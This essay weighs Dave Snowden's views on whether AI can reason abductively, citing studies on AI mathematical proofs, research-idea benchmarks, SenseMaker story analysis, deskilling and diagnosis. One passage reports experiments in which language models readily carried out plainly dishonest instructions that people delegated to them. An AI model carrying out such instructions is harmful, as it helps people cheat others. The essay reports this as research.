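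A finished proof is deductive, but the search for one isn't. A mathematician guesses that some intermediate statement is true because the theorem would then follow, which is close to what the nurse does with the staff shortage. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results, 63% of which were full solutions. It has since withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the results, which matters because a machine might find a counterexample by trying many cases, whereas a general proof usually needs an idea. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that the papers contain "clever new ideas", which mathematicians have yet to absorb.

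Squishy Computer's *LLMs for theory-building* offers an explanation that Snowden might accept. Induction can "simulate" abduction if a model makes a thousand guesses and a program throws out the bad ones. People also discard most of their ideas, so this is closer to human reasoning than it sounds. But it depends on having a program that can check the guesses. Lean can check a proof in minutes, but no program can check the nurse's theory about the rule. This suggests that machines will struggle in Snowden's complex domain, where patterns make sense only in retrospect.

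Choosing experiments is a little closer to ordinary working life. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models on eight AI research tasks. The model could only describe experiments and interpret the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, did the programming. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and used the best expert attempt on each task as the standard. A model that reached the expert's score in 20 hours of computing, where the expert had used 40, would count as twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it was probably better than the experts, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

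Snowden might not count this as abduction. In The Cynefin Company's *A brief conversation with Gary Klein*, he tells Klein, a psychologist who studies expert decisions, that an experiment is usually inductive because it tests a hypothesis, whereas shaking a tree to see what happens is abductive. But somebody has to think of the hypothesis, and think of a new one if the result is disappointing. The more serious limitation is that Jaffe and Sherburn set the research problem in advance and picked tasks that gave quick, checkable feedback.

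### Problems without answers

Machines do less well when nobody supplies the question. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared AI research proposals with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Snowden would more or less predict this weakness.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models to propose research based on papers available in 2025, then compared more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers in the same areas published in 2026. The models found the broad directions that researchers later pursued but fell well short on the concrete approaches. This supports Snowden less strongly than it first appears to, because Zhong and colleagues scored proposals partly by how closely they resembled human work. A model could therefore have lost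 marks for making the kind of unexpected connection he values. The result is better evidence that models don't think like a research community than that they lack new ideas.

Models also have trouble telling good ideas from bad ones. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether they could pick the better proposal in 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The researchers agreed with one another about 77% of the time. With only 92 pairs, the model's figure could be off by ten points either way, but even 70% would be below the researchers' figure.

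In the bean example, choosing among hypotheses was the easy part, because the contents of every bag were known and the best choice could be calculated from them. Nobody can make such a calculation for two research proposals, so choosing between them is harder. Machines now produce hypotheses by the thousand, but when there is no way to check them, there is still Snowden's own problem of abduction, which is how to tell whose hunch is right.

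### Believing against the evidence

In *Theory Is All You Need*, the management scholars Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg (2024) make a related argument that avoids some of Snowden's difficulties. They reject the view that human and machine cognition are both forms of information processing, with data going in and answers coming out. They argue that people can hold a belief that the available data don't yet support, work out what would have to be true for it to be right, and run experiments to produce the missing data. One of their examples is powered flight, which eminent scientists around 1900 thought impractical. A long record of failures supported the scientists' view. The Wright brothers disagreed, broke the problem into parts such as lift and steering, and tested each part.

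The Wrights had studied birds and earlier gliders, so they did have training data. Felin and Holweg can accept this, because their argument is about what people do with evidence and doesn't require insight to arise without it.

Some evidence for a difference between human and machine reasoning comes from the prompts Anthropic's researchers used when Claude Mythos found mathematical flaws in HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and in a weakened version of the encryption standard AES. Willison (2026) quotes several of them in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. In one, the researchers complain that models tend to assume such a problem is impossible and so don't try. In others, they refuse to let the model switch to an easier target and insist on a new attack worth publishing. The researchers supplied the stubborn belief that flaws existed, and Claude found them. But anyone can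 put that belief into a standing instruction, so the prompts are weak evidence of a permanent difference between people and machines.

### Three claims about machines

Snowden's claim that machines can't think abductively could mean that they can't produce good new hypotheses. The elliptic-curve seeds and the mathematical results refute this for problems where someone can check the answer. For problems where no one can, such as choosing a research question or working out why nurses resent a rule, there is less evidence, and it currently favors his view.

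He could also mean that machines don't reach their hypotheses as people do. That is probably true, since they read much more and can try so many routes, but benchmark scores are little evidence either way. OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the 372 results, so outsiders can't see much of how the model reached them. A difference in method also wouldn't mean that machines miss what is new. Claude was right that the seeds came from the clock, however it came to suspect this.

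Another possibility is that the machine has nothing at stake, which test scores can't rule out. The nurse began to wonder about the rule because it kept her from her child, and if she wrongly accuses the hospital of hiding a shortage, she will still have to work there. Valsorda set up his bounty partly because speculation about the seeds was harming trust in cryptography that he considered sound. Claude worked on the seeds because an employee asked it to. In Peirce's account, abduction begins with surprise. A program can register that a signal differs from its prediction, as in the heart monitor example, but in these cases people decided which surprises needed explaining.

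## What role does Snowden give AI in human sensemaking?

Snowden wants machines to help people notice things and people to decide what those things mean. One of his videos is titled *AI Can Assist Our Thinking But It Shouldn't Replace Our Judgement*. The most detailed version of this division of labour is in *Where Machines Work Best and Why Humans Remain Indispensable*, a March 2026 newsletter from his firm, The Cynefin Company, which goes through the Cynefin framework one domain at a time. The newsletter is signed by the team, not by Snowden.

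### Who leads in each domain

The team starts with the state of confusion, or aporia, at the centre of the framework. People have to work out what kind of situation they are in before they bring in a machine. If the situation is clear, machines can do most of the work, because they don't get tired and everyone agrees on the right response. On the nurse's ward, software could check that every shift has enough staff. People would write its rules and step in when conditions changed.

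In complicated work, such as diagnosing a patient, machines process the data and find correlations, while experts question the results and make the decisions. In complex work, people also run the experiments. If a hospital tries three versions of a handover rule, software might show that sick leave fell under one of them, but the staff would have to work out why and whether it matters. In chaos, people act first, and machines may help with monitoring later.

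The team says this approach avoids a debate about capability, but most of its reasons are about capability: that machines don't understand context or trade-offs, can't create meaning and can't lead in a crisis. The newsletter gives no evidence for any of these claims, and the last is too strong. In a motorway pile-up in fog, a car's automatic brakes may act before the driver has seen anything. The team could reply that this kind of emergency isn't really chaotic because engineers foresaw it, but then people would be in charge only of emergencies that nobody foresaw.

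Some companies seem to divide work in roughly this way. For *Beyond human-in-the-loop*, Hao, Demir and Eyers (2025) interviewed 28 managers, data scientists and engineers at nine firms known for their use of AI in operations and supply chains. AI contributed speed and pattern recognition in routine work, while people provided ethical oversight and judgement about context. The interviews show how these firms divide the work, but not whether a different division would work better.

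### From a story to a dot

The company's main tool for complex work is SenseMaker, software that collects short stories and lets the tellers interpret them. Snowden co-wrote a guide to it, *Using SenseMaker as a Research Tool* (Van der Merwe et al., 2019).

Suppose the hospital wants to know how its staff experience handovers. It asks every nurse to describe a handover she would tell a new colleague about. The prompt allows for good and bad experiences, and it doesn't ask for an opinion of the rule because that might produce only platitudes. Our nurse writes a few lines about the evening when the after-school club rang, and gives her story a title.

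She then sees a triangle, called a triad, with a label at each corner: "the patient", "the rules" and "life outside work". She places a dot to show how much each mattered in her story. The software turns its position into three scores:

score for a corner = 100 × (distance from the dot to the opposite side) / (height of the triangle)

The distances from a point inside an equilateral triangle to its three sides always add up to the triangle's height, so the scores add up to 100. Her scores are 25 for the patient, 15 for the rules and 60 for life outside work. She may also get a slider between two extremes, such as "too much supervision" and "too little". Both ends are bad, so she can't easily guess which answer the manager would like.

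She does all this without seeing anyone else's answers. In the HappySignals interview, Snowden explains that once people discuss their answers, the dominant people start to control the interpretation.

Suppose 240 nurses respond, with these invented results:

| Group of stories | Number | The patient | The rules | Life outside work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to "the rules" | 150 | 15 | 70 | 15 |
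| Close to "life outside work" | 84 | 20 | 15 | 65 |
| Close to "the patient" | 6 | 80 | 10 | 10 |

The average scores are about 18, 49 and 32, which describe none of the three groups. A report that gave only the averages would hide both the split and the six outliers. The manager reads those six stories and finds that they all describe night shifts on which a patient nearly missed a dose of medicine during the handover, although nobody had asked about medicine.

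The staff then meet to discuss the patterns. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe the aim as "more stories like these, fewer stories like those". The hospital tries a 15-minute overlap between shifts on two wards and collects more stories to see whether the near misses become rarer.

Little of this requires AI. Snowden wants decision-makers to read the original stories, even though a language model could summarize all 240 in a minute. In slides for a January 2026 talk, *RSGT2026 Dave Snowden Keynote*, he advises them to "remove all interpretative layers". One slide, on a project with the Royal College of Nursing, quotes someone who used to feel she was speaking for the nurses at board meetings and now says "their voices are in the room with me". The slide describes its text as anecdotal.

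One layer of interpretation remains, because somebody has to choose the labels. Like the list of bags in the bean example, the scores can only reflect possibilities that someone thought to include, although the stories can go further. Van der Merwe and colleagues recommend at least 200 stories and warn that the numbers are indicative at best and can't establish causes. They also point out that a triad's scores tend to correlate negatively because they must add up to 100, and an analyst could mistake this for a finding.

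They also report that some respondents found the process therapeutic, but that in another project participants abandoned the survey and the decision-makers who had commissioned it gave up. The 2014 working paper on that project is subtitled *A Method Tested and Rejected*. At the time, anyone with a project's access code could read even the stories whose tellers had asked for confidentiality, which would matter a great deal to a nurse complaining about her employer.

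Snowden founded The Cynefin Company, which sells SenseMaker and training, so it has a commercial interest in the view that people must do the interpreting. Four of the other authors worked for the company or sold consulting on SenseMaker. One test would be to give a language model the stories without the dots, ask it to place the dots, and compare its placements with the tellers' own. A close match would suggest that the tellers' interpretations add little, while a poor match would support Snowden's view that meaning belongs to people.

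### Choosing what the machine learns from

Snowden's main advice to organisations that use AI is to design their own training data instead of relying on models trained on whatever someone could scrape from the web. He told HappySignals that such models will reinforce the prejudices of the past. He told Amplifying Cognition that his company first developed SenseMaker to produce balanced training data, although Van der Merwe and colleagues trace its origins to knowledge management. He also said that retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model consults chosen documents before answering, isn't enough.

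Snowden proposes a specific use for AI, which he calls anticipatory triggers. Developers would train a system on many small pieces of history, such as events that preceded terrorist attacks or novel solutions to poverty. When a similar pattern began to appear, the system would alert a person, who would investigate. The alert would need to come early enough, but the system wouldn't need to explain anything.

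This is a sensible job for a machine, but by Snowden's own argument an alarm trained on past attacks will miss a new kind of attack, so he would still need people to look at outliers. His advice also works better for small, specialised systems than for language models, which learn from far more text than any hospital could collect. A hospital could train an existing model further on its own stories, but that model would already have learned from scraped text.

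### Meeting machines half way

In Cognitive Edge's *Swarm 'intelligence' 2 of 2* (2019), Snowden ranked AI with nuclear war, biological engineering and global warming as an existential threat. He also said AI had valuable uses, including better medical diagnosis. He responded to the question of whether computers would soon exceed human intelligence by saying that "we are currently planning to meet them half way", because spreadsheets, rigid processes and reliance on devices were making people more like machines. He called this a rhetorical device but said he stood by it.

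In the same post, he compared AI to a swarm, which reacts to stimuli without intention or ethics. His example was computer trading, where algorithms respond to one another and can set off a crash that nobody intended.

In December 2023 Snowden said of AI on Amplifying Cognition, "I wouldn't be worried if it was going to be intelligent." He was scared because it was only a very fast set of algorithms. He mentioned bots that tailor lies to individual voters and a few super-rich people who decide how the technology develops, but he thought the main danger was that people would come to depend on AI. As an example of an ability being lost, he said that he can smell snow coming but his children can't.

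In the danger Snowden describes, some people use AI to manipulate others, and many more stop exercising their own judgement. The machine itself has no goals, unlike the superintelligent system people usually fear, which outsmarts its makers and pursues goals they didn't want. His remedies are therefore mostly about people. He wants ethics to be part of engineers' core education rather than added in later training, and in 2023 his company was testing whether employees could tell real data from AI-generated data. Mannaz's *Beyond the algorithm*, an announcement of a London masterclass he was due to co-lead in September 2026, promises "Gaining value from AI without depending on it".

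The two fears are compatible, since people who have stopped checking a machine are less likely to notice when it goes wrong. Snowden's belief that AI isn't intelligent is harder to defend after the mathematical results of 2026. His worry about dependence would hold even if AI were intelligent, and it becomes more serious as machines improve, because few people come to depend on a tool that is usually wrong. The snow example is weaker than he seems to think, because his children have weather forecasts, which are more useful than a sense of smell as long as their phones work.

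### Does using AI weaken judgement?

According to HappySignals, Snowden says there is now "strong evidence" that people who use AI lose the capacity to exercise judgement, particularly moral judgement. The article names no study, and its author says he is interpreting what Snowden told him, so the wording may not be Snowden's.

Some of the best-known evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious spots. They compared procedures done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage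 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

That would be a worrying loss in so short a time. But nobody assigned procedures to the two periods at random, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of it. By contrast, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees who learned with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those trained conventionally, though the study covered only six doctors. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, another review, reports that randomised trials consistently find higher detection rates while AI is in use, especially for tiny growths, although it isn't clear that this saves lives.

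A randomised experiment suggests that an AI tool's design affects whether it harms learning. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practising mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice, but in a later exam without it they scored 17% lower than students who had practised without one. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the lower exam scores.

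None of this concerns moral judgement, and the closest evidence comes from *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025). Participants rolled a die and earned more for reporting higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the numbers themselves, but only 12% to 16% were honest when they delegated the reporting to a machine by choosing a goal between accuracy and profit. Setting a goal let them get the machine to cheat without telling it to lie. In other experiments, language models were much more likely than human agents to carry out plainly dishonest instructions, so delegating to a machine can remove a person who might have refused.

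This shows that AI can make dishonesty easier, but not that it destroys the capacity for moral judgement. To show that, researchers would have to take the AI away and find that its users had become less honest on their own. Delegation also caused problems long before AI. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) describes an earlier experiment in which people who chose someone to donate money on their behalf tended to pick whoever would donate least. In the paper's own experiment, however, delegating to artificial agents encouraged cooperation in a game where a group loses money unless its members contribute enough to a common fund.

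The evidence for Snowden's claim is suggestive but not strong. People can lose skills or fail to develop them when a machine does the work, and they can behave worse when it gives them a moral excuse, but both effects depend on how they use the machine.

### AI as part of the mind

Andy Clark, the philosopher of predictive processing, is more optimistic. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he argues that people have always built thinking systems out of brains and tools. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will weaken memory. It probably did, but it also let people think in ways they couldn't before. Clark expects something similar from AI, if people learn which of its suggestions to trust.

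One of his examples is the board game Go. After programs began to beat the best players, human players made more original moves, and not simply by copying the programs. They could study with a program but still had to play without it. The Turkish students who could ask a chatbot for answers had less reason to learn.

Clark's view is awkward for Snowden, who cites him for the idea that people store knowledge in one another's stories. If the nurse's thinking can extend into her colleagues' stories, it could presumably extend into a chatbot too. Snowden could answer that talking with colleagues exercises her judgement, while asking a chatbot replaces it. That may be true of a chatbot that gives answers, but much less so of one that gives hints.

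### Who should make the diagnosis?

Medical diagnosis is a good test of the rule that people should lead in complicated work. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study, published in *Science* that October, in which the company's MAI-DxO system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases. Both could ask questions and order tests. The AI correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while the physicians correctly diagnosed 36%, even with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

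A simulated case leaves out a lot, such as a frightened patient who describes her symptoms confusingly. Generalists would also normally refer the hardest cases to specialists. Even so, if people should lead because they are better at finding the answer, these results count heavily against the rule.

Giving a physician the final say doesn't necessarily help either. Suppose the AI is right on 83 of 100 cases. The physician corrects five of its 17 errors but overrules it on eight cases it got right. Together they get 80 right, three fewer than the AI alone. Having the final say helps only if the physician is good at telling when the AI is wrong, and one who gets 36 of the 100 cases right on her own may not be.

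Accountability is a better reason to keep people in charge. A family can ask a doctor to explain a mistake, and a regulator can stop her from practising. A diagnosis also doesn't settle whether an 85-year-old should have surgery, because that depends on what she wants from the time she has left. But accountability requires only that a named person answers for the decision, so a hospital could use a doctor who signs whatever the machine recommends, which is what Snowden means by meeting machines half way.

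The remaining aim is to keep human skill alive. The company wiki's page *Abduction* touches on this when it warns that overusing AI might stifle people's ability to think abductively. Doctors need skill to catch a machine's errors and to work when it fails. But if they practise by working without AI, some patients will get worse care. A hospital could instead have doctors record their own diagnosis before they see the machine's. Doctors would keep practising, patients would still benefit from the machine, and the hospital would learn whether doctors or the machine are more accurate on each kind of case. SenseMaker already does something similar by having each person interpret a story before seeing what anyone else thinks.
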